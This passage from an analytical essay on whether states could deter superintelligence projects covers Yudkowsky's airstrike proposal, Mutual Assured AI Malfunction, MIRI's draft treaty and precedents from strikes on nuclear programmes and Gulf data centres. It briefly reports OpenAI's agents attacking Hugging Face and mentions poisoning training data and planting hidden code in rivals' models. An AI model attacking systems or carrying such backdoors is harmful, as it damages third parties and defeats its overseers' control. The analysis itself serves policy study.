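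With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will too. The threshold is this low because being left behind is only a small loss in this example. If the state that holds back alone gets −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 72 percent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared dangers, such as misaligned AI, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Whether leaders would trust each other enough depends largely on what they could verify.

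After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

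The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an attack by a company's AI agents for an attack by the other government. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government might have blamed the United States, and a quick explanation could have mattered a great deal. But the channel can't by itself assure either side that the other will stay restrained after gaining a decisive advantage. The dialogue could provide that assurance only by producing commitments that each government could check and that would still bind the stronger side after the balance of power changed.

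## Would threatening to attack AI projects stop them?

If the leading state can't convincingly promise restraint, its rivals may try to restrain it with threats. These threats succeed only if the rivals never have to carry them out. Deterrence has failed once missiles hit a data centre, even if they destroy it.

### Three proposals

Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal in his 2023 *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train the most powerful AI systems, and to track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as software became more efficient. Militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing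 to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quotes his demand that the ban be "indefinite and worldwide".

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign the treaty. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce the threat well in advance, because he thinks both world wars started when countries failed to make clear what they would fight over. He said the announcement would matter even if the data centre were harmless, since the other country needs to know what the allies believe and what they will do. A clear warning can prevent a war that nobody expected, but it doesn't correct the allies' belief if they are wrong about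 the danger. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he didn't expect governments to adopt his plan.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without inviting its own ruin. They describe five steps of increasing severity:

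1. Spies learn what a rival's AI project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Armed forces attack data centres or power plants physically.
5. The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict in other ways.

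Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. In their view, a rival has reason to sabotage a superintelligence project whether it fears that the developer will control the machine and dominate others, or lose control of it and cause human extinction, so MAIM draws on both fears.

The third proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban new training runs on a scale that companies had already reached. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips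 in a monitored facility.

### Article XII

Article XII of the draft allows any member state to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The state needs credible evidence that someone is working to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement's rules, or imminently intends to. The target can be a member, a non-member or a private group, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. The state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency or when time is short. Governments could often use this exception to skip those measures, because a government frightened enough to bomb a data centre will usually think that time is short.

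The attacker must aim only to prevent superintelligence, not to take territory, change a government or seize resources. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". At the start, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains the attack's purpose, identifies its targets, states the conditions for ending it and promises to stop when they are met. It must stop as soon as the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

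Other members promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, then reviews the attack. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can require the attacker to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

These rules are much more detailed than anything in the other two proposals, but they have serious gaps. A single member can start an attack on its own judgement, since the review comes afterwards. The draft requires council consensus for surprise inspections and amendments. If reviews also required it, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, so it wouldn't cover an attacked country that had never signed.

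A state that withdraws from the agreement has to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after it left, members could attack it if they found credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. The draft calls such attacks self-defence, but many of them would stretch that legal claim because they would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

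| | Yudkowsky's ban | MAIM | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Every country, including those that don't sign | Any state that makes a bid for dominance | Members by treaty, and outsiders by the threat of force |
| What triggers force | A large GPU cluster outside the agreement | A project that a rival considers too dangerous | Credible evidence of prohibited work towards superintelligence |
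| Who decides | The allied countries | Each rival for itself | Any member, with a review afterwards |
| Purpose | An indefinite ban | A balance between rivals | A ban until the work is safe, possibly for decades |

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. Their objection is much weaker against MIRI's draft, which includes inspections and the threat of attack.

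The difference in purpose is harder to resolve. Preventing any rival from getting far ahead might satisfy a state that fears domination, but not one that fears extinction, because two evenly matched rivals could each build a machine that nobody could control. MAIM would help with that danger only if at least one of them recognized the danger in time and was also willing to hold back.

### Does the standoff already exist?

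Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Elsewhere in the same work, they write more cautiously that states are approaching such a standoff and that it could emerge.

The argument that threats would work relies mostly on evidence that AI projects are vulnerable. Spies can get into company messages through a single unknown software flaw, and no current defence protects a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

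This makes sabotage look possible, but being vulnerable to it isn't enough to deter developers. They also have to expect sabotage and change their plans because of it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tests the claim by imagining that the United States leads and China considers an attack. Delaney had already written a critique of MAIM with Peter Wildeford. He combines arguments from critics at IAPS, RAND and MIRI, where David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, also wrote about MAIM's weaknesses. He also includes arguments from Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to the critics.

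Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of slowing American AI development by six months or more.

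His second step counts actual attacks, so the 25 percent isn't the chance of peaceful deterrence. His figures also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't back down, or about two such cases for every three in which it does. Many of those cases might stop short of nuclear war, and some of the attacks might be purely digital.

### What a threat needs

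A developer will be deterred only if it knows what would provoke an attack. It also has to expect its rivals to notice the project in time, to be able to stop it and to be willing to try. And it has to believe that those rivals will leave it alone if it complies.

Suppose a state would gain 10 by completing a dominant AI, lose 5 if rivals wrecked the project, and gain 3 by holding back in peace. It sees an 80 percent chance that rivals would detect the project in time, the same chance that they would then attack, and the same chance that the attack would work. Rivals would then stop the project about 51 percent of the time. Ignoring the damage from failed attacks, going ahead is worth about 2.3 on average, which is less than 3, so the state holds back. If any one of the three chances falls to 70 percent, going ahead is worth about 3.3, and the state does so. A fairly strong threat can therefore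 fail to deter a state after a modest drop in just one of these chances.

Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is a single event, an AI project has no obvious moment at which it becomes intolerable, so it lacks a visible red line. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its training runs little by little and never give China a clear reason to act. But he replies that a vague threat can still deter, as when Russian pilots stay cautious because they don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot. He adds that a state can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and escalating.

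The second reply works only if the victim knows that somebody attacked it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some forms of sabotage because they leave few traces, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide the damage. But a company that blames its own software for a failed run will fix the software and try again, so secret sabotage can delay a project without the company learning that it has crossed a limit.

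MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations is far clearer. It is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A country could therefore exceed it with a harmless model or build a dangerous one below it.

**Timely detection.** Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, because American companies probably can't keep its spies out. He also expects the move to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to react. But a software breakthrough could surprise China, and predicting what an unprecedented machine will do is much harder than stealing a plan.

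In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarizes a critique of MAIM that he wrote at RAND with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A rough calculation supports their doubt. Suppose one of 50 suspicious sites is dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of dangerous sites and 10 percent of harmless ones. The agencies would flag about five harmless sites on average, and a flagged site would have only about a 16 percent chance of being the dangerous one.

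MIRI's draft would reduce such errors by tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and allowing up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. A member accused of a breach would have to explain within five days. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies or treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

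**The ability to stop the project.** The three RAND critics argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM have a smaller task in mind, because interrupting one project may only require disabling the few places with enough chips to train the system. Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated. An attacker could also plant hidden code in a model, or claim to have done so, to make its owner afraid to trust it with military work. But a large country can move its work to other data centres, so stopping the project for long would require an attack closer to the one the RAND critics describe.

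Sabotage may also become less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that cyberattacks have rarely done great damage, even in wars between states with strong hacking forces. They expect AI projects to become better protected, partly because AI systems can find and repair flaws in software. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire at the wrong data centre because it had misjudged where its rival was training the dangerous system.

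Keeping AI projects easy to sabotage would also help terrorists. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their work and wouldn't need missiles to interrupt it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop terrorists from stealing powerful models, and weaker security would make that theft easier.

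China may doubt that it could attack American soil without starting a larger war. The United States may think China is bluffing because, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that if a state reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could use the machine to prevent the attack. The rival would therefore have to attack early, when its evidence was weakest.

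In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky proposed that nuclear-armed allies make the threat believable by declaring openly that they would run some risk of nuclear war. This would show the other side what the allies intend, but it wouldn't make carrying out the threat any less dangerous. The threat would be most believable from leaders who were certain that AI would otherwise cause extinction, because they would have nothing to lose by attacking. Leaders who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent would find the decision much harder.

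The threat MIRI proposes would be strongest against a small state that faced both the United States and China, and weakest if one of those two broke the agreement. That weakness matters because the two countries have most of the world's leading projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not stop others, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Joint enforcement could give the two powers time to stop latecomers, but each would still depend mainly on the other's willingness to keep the agreement.

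**Safety for those who comply.** A threat gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back is safer than racing. In the earlier example, the state was slightly better off holding back. If it expects a 10 percent chance of attack even when it holds back, that choice is worth 2.2, less than the 2.3 it expects from racing. Two nervous rivals, each with a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake, would create roughly that risk.

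This is a particular weakness of MAIM, because a state can expect sabotage if even one rival thinks its project is too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger with inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from attempts at dominance. They also suggest AI inspectors that could report whether a project follows the rules without revealing its secrets, and off-switches that rivals would control jointly. They want states to agree on the steps of escalation and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible, but they require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

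Without them, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing suspicion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that MAIM works only if all the important decision-makers already understand and believe in it. They also worry that states would train their AI systems to defeat powerful enemies, which could make the systems seek power and become harder to control. But a race without threats has similar dangers, and they can't say which is more likely to lead to nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves most attention if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close and no better protection is ready.

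### When the target is no longer a building

All three proposals work best while advanced AI needs large, expensive and visible data centres. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now.

Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, can together do roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. They would need about two years to do 10²⁴ operations and about a week to do 10²². Four years of progress could therefore reduce a job that needs a large data centre to one that two servers in an office could finish in a week. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation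 needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

Data centres with more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes them easier to hide. Developers may also learn to train a system on many small groups of chips in different places, so that no single strike could stop the training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but probably couldn't halt it permanently.

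Software that lets people build advanced AI with fewer chips is a more serious problem for a ban than for a balance between rivals. Better software also helps the owners of large data centres, so destroying those centres might still prevent one state from getting far ahead, which could satisfy a state that fears domination. But a machine that can escape control is dangerous however many other people have one, so a ban fails as soon as anyone can build such a machine with a few chips. MIRI's ban might also have to last for decades, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect their standoff to last that long.

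For this reason MIRI's draft would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and more efficient chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of their jobs, and the United States and China would place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. They admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might work unnoticed on a different approach to AI.

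Air strikes would do little against such a group, because bombing can't destroy an idea and several groups may have the same one. Article XII's examples of Protective Actions mainly target hardware and facilities, although the list is open-ended. Delaney's list of actions a state might take under MAIM includes killing leading researchers, and a policy of force could lead to such killings once buildings mattered less. To enforce a ban on research, governments would have to rely mostly on police, informers and researchers willing to obey the law.

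### Alternatives to the threat

Mazarr proposes replacing threats with restraint and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also watch foreign projects closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to damage. It would disperse, hide and defend its data centres, and keep the ability to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and strike back, which gave neither side a reason to strike first.

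Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances. If so, no state would face a sudden choice between attacking and submitting, and his plan looks much safer than MAIM. If one project pulled far ahead within months, promises and stronger power grids might not reassure the state left behind. The plan also does less to deal with a machine that escapes control. It includes work on aligning AI, but dispersed and well-defended data centres would be harder for anyone else to shut down in an emergency.

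Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would also make the American AI industry more resilient and keep the country's options open without restricting the pace of AI progress. Both this strategy and Mazarr's plan conflict directly with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to disable each other's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

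Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international agreements under which reckless development would leave a country worse off than compliance. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but concede that few people have worked out in detail how to enforce such agreements on the major powers.

John Draper (2020) proposes a treaty to address war itself. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, he argues that a superintelligence would be especially dangerous in a world where states still treat war as normal. A state might use it to fight for world domination, or the machine might fight on its own behalf, and the first kind of war could turn into the second. Carayannis and Draper (2022) develop the argument in a paper of the same title and propose the same treaty as the remedy.

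A later book chapter, Carayannis (2023), considers a narrower treaty that would ban AI cyberweapons, but warns that a major power could conspire to evade it. The chapter therefore proposes the much broader peace treaty as a partial solution. A power willing to break the cyberweapons ban might also break a promise of peace. A more peaceful world would still reduce the fear of domination that drives a race, but it wouldn't stop a peaceful laboratory from losing control of its machine.

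### Where governments stand

As of early October 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government is publicly known to have adopted any of these threats or formally renounced attacks on the other's AI projects. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Mazarr judges that neither yet thinks in terms of MAIM. He writes that American officials expect to stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese officials see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

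Either government could have secret plans to sabotage the other's projects. Such plans might delay a project, but they can't deter a developer who doesn't know about them. The talks that the two governments announced in September 2026 could lead to the confidence-building and transparency measures that Scher and colleagues would start with. Even then, the two countries would be far from jointly threatening to bomb anyone who builds a superintelligence.

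## What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes and data centres?

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do either if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policies were far apart. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter attackers.

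The link with past fighting was strong, with an estimated effect 2.8 times its standard error. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's original data and code and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but doesn't prove that past fighting was the cause.

Fuhrmann's later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941 and describes others that at least seven governments considered but didn't carry out. Egypt, for example, had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Most of the actual attacks took place during wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two in peacetime,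 both by Israel.

The case histories fit poorly with the finding that costs don't deter attackers. According to Fuhrmann, India held back partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States left Chinese and North Korean plants alone partly because it expected a costly war. This may be because the statistical study also counts attacks that governments only considered. A government that plans a raid but drops it for fear of reprisals still appears in the data as a case.

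Looking only at attacks that took place makes force seem more effective than it is, because governments choose targets they think they can destroy. Suppose a raid has an 80 percent chance of working against each of three nuclear programmes that depend on a single building, and a 20 percent chance against each of seven that are spread over many sites. If governments attack only the first three, the record will show that raids usually work, although the average chance across all ten is 38 percent. A record of attacks also leaves out programmes that ended without one. The Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa's programme in the 1970s, but South Africa later gave up its bombs voluntarily.

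### From Osirak to Iran

| Target | Attacker's aim | Effect on the programme | Retaliation | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Deny Iraq plutonium for bombs | Lost the reactor and had to take a slower route | None at the time | Started a secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Stop a reactor before it began operating | Lost the reactor; no known replacement | None | Bulldozed the site |
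| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | Slow enrichment without an open attack | Lost about 1,000 centrifuges; the delay is disputed | Possibly cyberattacks on American banks | Replaced the machines and expanded enrichment |
| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium | Estimated time to a bomb rose by about six months | Missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar | Shut inspectors out of the damaged sites |
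| Iran, from February 2026 | Prevent a bomb and weaken Iran's armed forces | American estimate unchanged by May | Missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states | Refused inspections until the war ends |

Israel's raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs". The raid destroyed the reactor, and France, Iraq's main supplier, refused to help the programme afterwards.

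But Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Her 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how rather than to make plutonium for bombs. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times the money to the work. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

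An attack can therefore delay a programme and still make a bomb more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a raid there is a 20 percent chance that a state will try to build a bomb in the next ten years, and a 60 percent chance that it will succeed if it tries. The chance of a bomb is then 12 percent. If a raid halves the chance of success but makes the state 80 percent likely to try, the chance of a bomb doubles to 24 percent. Saddam might have started a weapons programme even without an attack, particularly during his long war with Iran. But anyone estimating the effect of a raid has to consider the owner's reaction as well as the damage to the reactor.

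The Syrian raid looks more successful. Israel bombed the reactor before it was running, and Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the attack. President George W. Bush had refused to order a US strike because he expected "severe blowback". Syria didn't retaliate, and there is no sign that it rebuilt the reactor. The raid may not fully explain this, because civil war broke out in Syria four years later and the area around the site fell to the jihadist group Islamic State.

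Braut-Hegghammer suggests that attacks may work best against countries that have barely begun, because starting again looks too expensive. Countries that have already mastered the technology can rebuild more quickly and have more reason to want a bomb. An attacker therefore has another reason to strike early, when it has the least evidence.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made Iran's centrifuges at Natanz spin at speeds that damaged them while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost roughly 1,000 machines, about a tenth of those installed, and their estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years. The worm killed nobody and didn't start a war, but it spread to computers around the world. After security researchers exposed it in 2010, Iran could look for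 the flaws it had used. American prosecutors later charged Iranians over cyberattacks on US banks that many analysts saw as retaliation for Stuxnet.

### What the bombing of Iran achieved

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that an air attack on Iran would accomplish much, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had enough experts to rebuild without much foreign help. They also thought an attack unlikely, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries attacked each other directly in 2024, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) points out that Iran was vulnerable because it was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but had no bomb to deter them.

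American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could build a weapon in about three to six months if it decided to. After the June 2025 strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to a Reuters report relayed in Ukrainian by LB.ua (*Reuters*, 2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three known enrichment sites, but by this measure they delayed a weapon by only about six months. The actual delay could be much longer, since the estimate assumes that Iran starts building a bomb at once.

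The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After two months of war, the American estimate had not changed, partly because the campaign concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Iran also apparently still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors believed that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, too deep for most bombs to reach.

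Officials disagree about how much the attacks achieved. In Israel National News' *US report*, a White House spokeswoman says that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and that the 2026 war destroyed the arms industry that protected them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that Iran is less dangerous because it has lost much of its air defence. Israel has also killed leading nuclear scientists. These losses could matter even though they haven't changed the official estimate. But a country can still have uranium after its factories are destroyed, so damage to buildings doesn't show how close it is to a bomb.

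When he announced the February attack, President Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association disputes that the programme posed an imminent military threat. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. But his evidence is limited because Iran has kept his inspectors out of the sites.

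Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still couldn't verify the location or condition of the 440 kilograms. It had also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It was especially worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never seen. Iran had told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, but the bombing started first (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, citing Reuters). The attacks damaged the programme and made it much harder for outsiders to see what was left.

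The strikes also led to a longer conflict. Most of the heavy fighting ended in April, and the two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but Trump suspended the ceasefire on 8 July. That month, American analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In mid-November, Iran and the United States were still attacking each other's forces, and Iran said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good.

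### The data centres in the Gulf

Iran's retaliation included what may have been the first deliberate attack by a state on commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026 drones hit two centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organizations. Another drone landed near a centre in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from putting out fires.

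404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 services were disrupted at first. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that civilians had trouble with banking, payments, transport and food delivery. A few AWS services were working again by 3 March, but the company warned that recovery would be slow. In April, a second group of data centres went down in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline.

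AWS normally protects customers by spreading their work over several groups of data centres, so that one group can fail without stopping the others. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS's admission that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded" what this system could withstand. In September, Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that AWS had given up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three groups of centres in the UAE. It was still working on the other two. Most customers had resumed work in other parts of the world, many long before September.

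Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed another attack in July, this time with cruise missiles. They said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain in response to American strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant (AzerNEWS, *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*). Nobody had independently confirmed the claim at the time.

None of Iran's stated reasons was to stop anyone from developing AI. After the March attack, the state-controlled Fars News Agency said the aim in Bahrain was to identify how such centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American armed forces use AWS to run a version of Claude, but Buzatu finds no public proof that the damaged centres were doing military work. Iran also published a list of other technology companies' sites as possible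 targets, calling them extensions of its enemies' power (Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026)). Iran was at war with countries that use AI, and it had no apparent interest in whether anyone was building a superintelligence.

The strikes still support the claim that data centres are vulnerable to physical attack, since drones put large commercial ones out of action for more than six months. But customers with backups carried on elsewhere. The UAE is also considering spreading out its planned AI data centres and putting some underground. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of one huge complex there but still hadn't signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The attacks can't be the only reason for the delay, because the deal was announced ten months before them.

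### Why AI would be a harder target

A rival needs months or years to replace destroyed enriched uranium, but a trained AI model can be copied in hours. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Bombing the building where a developer trained it would accomplish little if the developer had a copy elsewhere, as most of Amazon's customers did.

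A model still in training is more vulnerable, because training needs thousands of chips running together. But developers regularly save copies as they train, so if an attack wrecked the site, they would lose only the work since the last copy and could resume once they found enough chips. How long that took would depend on how many spare chips they had, so an attack could badly delay a small developer but barely interrupt a large one.

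Uranium is also easier to account for than software. While inspectors had access, they could record Iran's stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, and enrichment to 60 percent was a warning because ordinary power stations need only a few percent. Data centres are easy to find, but the same chips can process customers' questions one day and train a dangerous model the next. Buzatu points out that cloud companies move work between sites and outsiders can rarely tell what a particular site is doing. A state that bombed a data centre on suspicion might disrupt a bank's services without destroying the model. If intelligence agencies can lose track of hundreds of kilograms of uranium, they could also lose track of a model stored on a portable drive.

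The best parallel between AI and nuclear programmes is the supply of chips. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway because they believed that Germany's nuclear programme depended on it. Advanced AI similarly depends on a few chip factories, many of them in Taiwan, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But destroying these suppliers would also deprive the attacker and most of the world's electronics industry of chips. Chips already in use would survive, and developers could keep finding ways to train better models on them. Governments can also restrict chip sales without using force.

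A six-month delay might satisfy a state that only wants to catch up with its rival, but it would help much less if the state fears extinction. Israel could treat an Iraqi bomb as a problem involving one country, but several companies in at least two countries are working on advanced AI, and if one were attacked, the others could overtake it during the delay.

The biggest difference is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China have many. Fuhrmann and Kreps left nuclear-armed targets out of their study, so its finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers may not apply to the United States or China. The cases Fuhrmann describes that did involve nuclear-armed targets are not encouraging for an attacker. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, but it did so during a war, and the missiles missed. The Soviet Union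 seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but didn't.

The factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified apply better to an American attack on China than to a Chinese attack on America. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have sharply different foreign policies, but only China is an autocracy. In Fuhrmann's survey, none of the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons was against a democracy. His survey offers no precedent for the Chinese attack on American data centres that Katzke and Futerman imagine, though it is weak evidence about a future with superintelligence.

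The closest precedent for a preventive attack between the United States and China is one that President Kennedy seriously considered in the early 1960s to stop China from getting the bomb. His government's options included sabotage by Taiwanese agents and even small nuclear weapons. Although China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, American officials decided that an attack was not worth the consequences, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

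## Would international law allow an attack to stop superintelligence?

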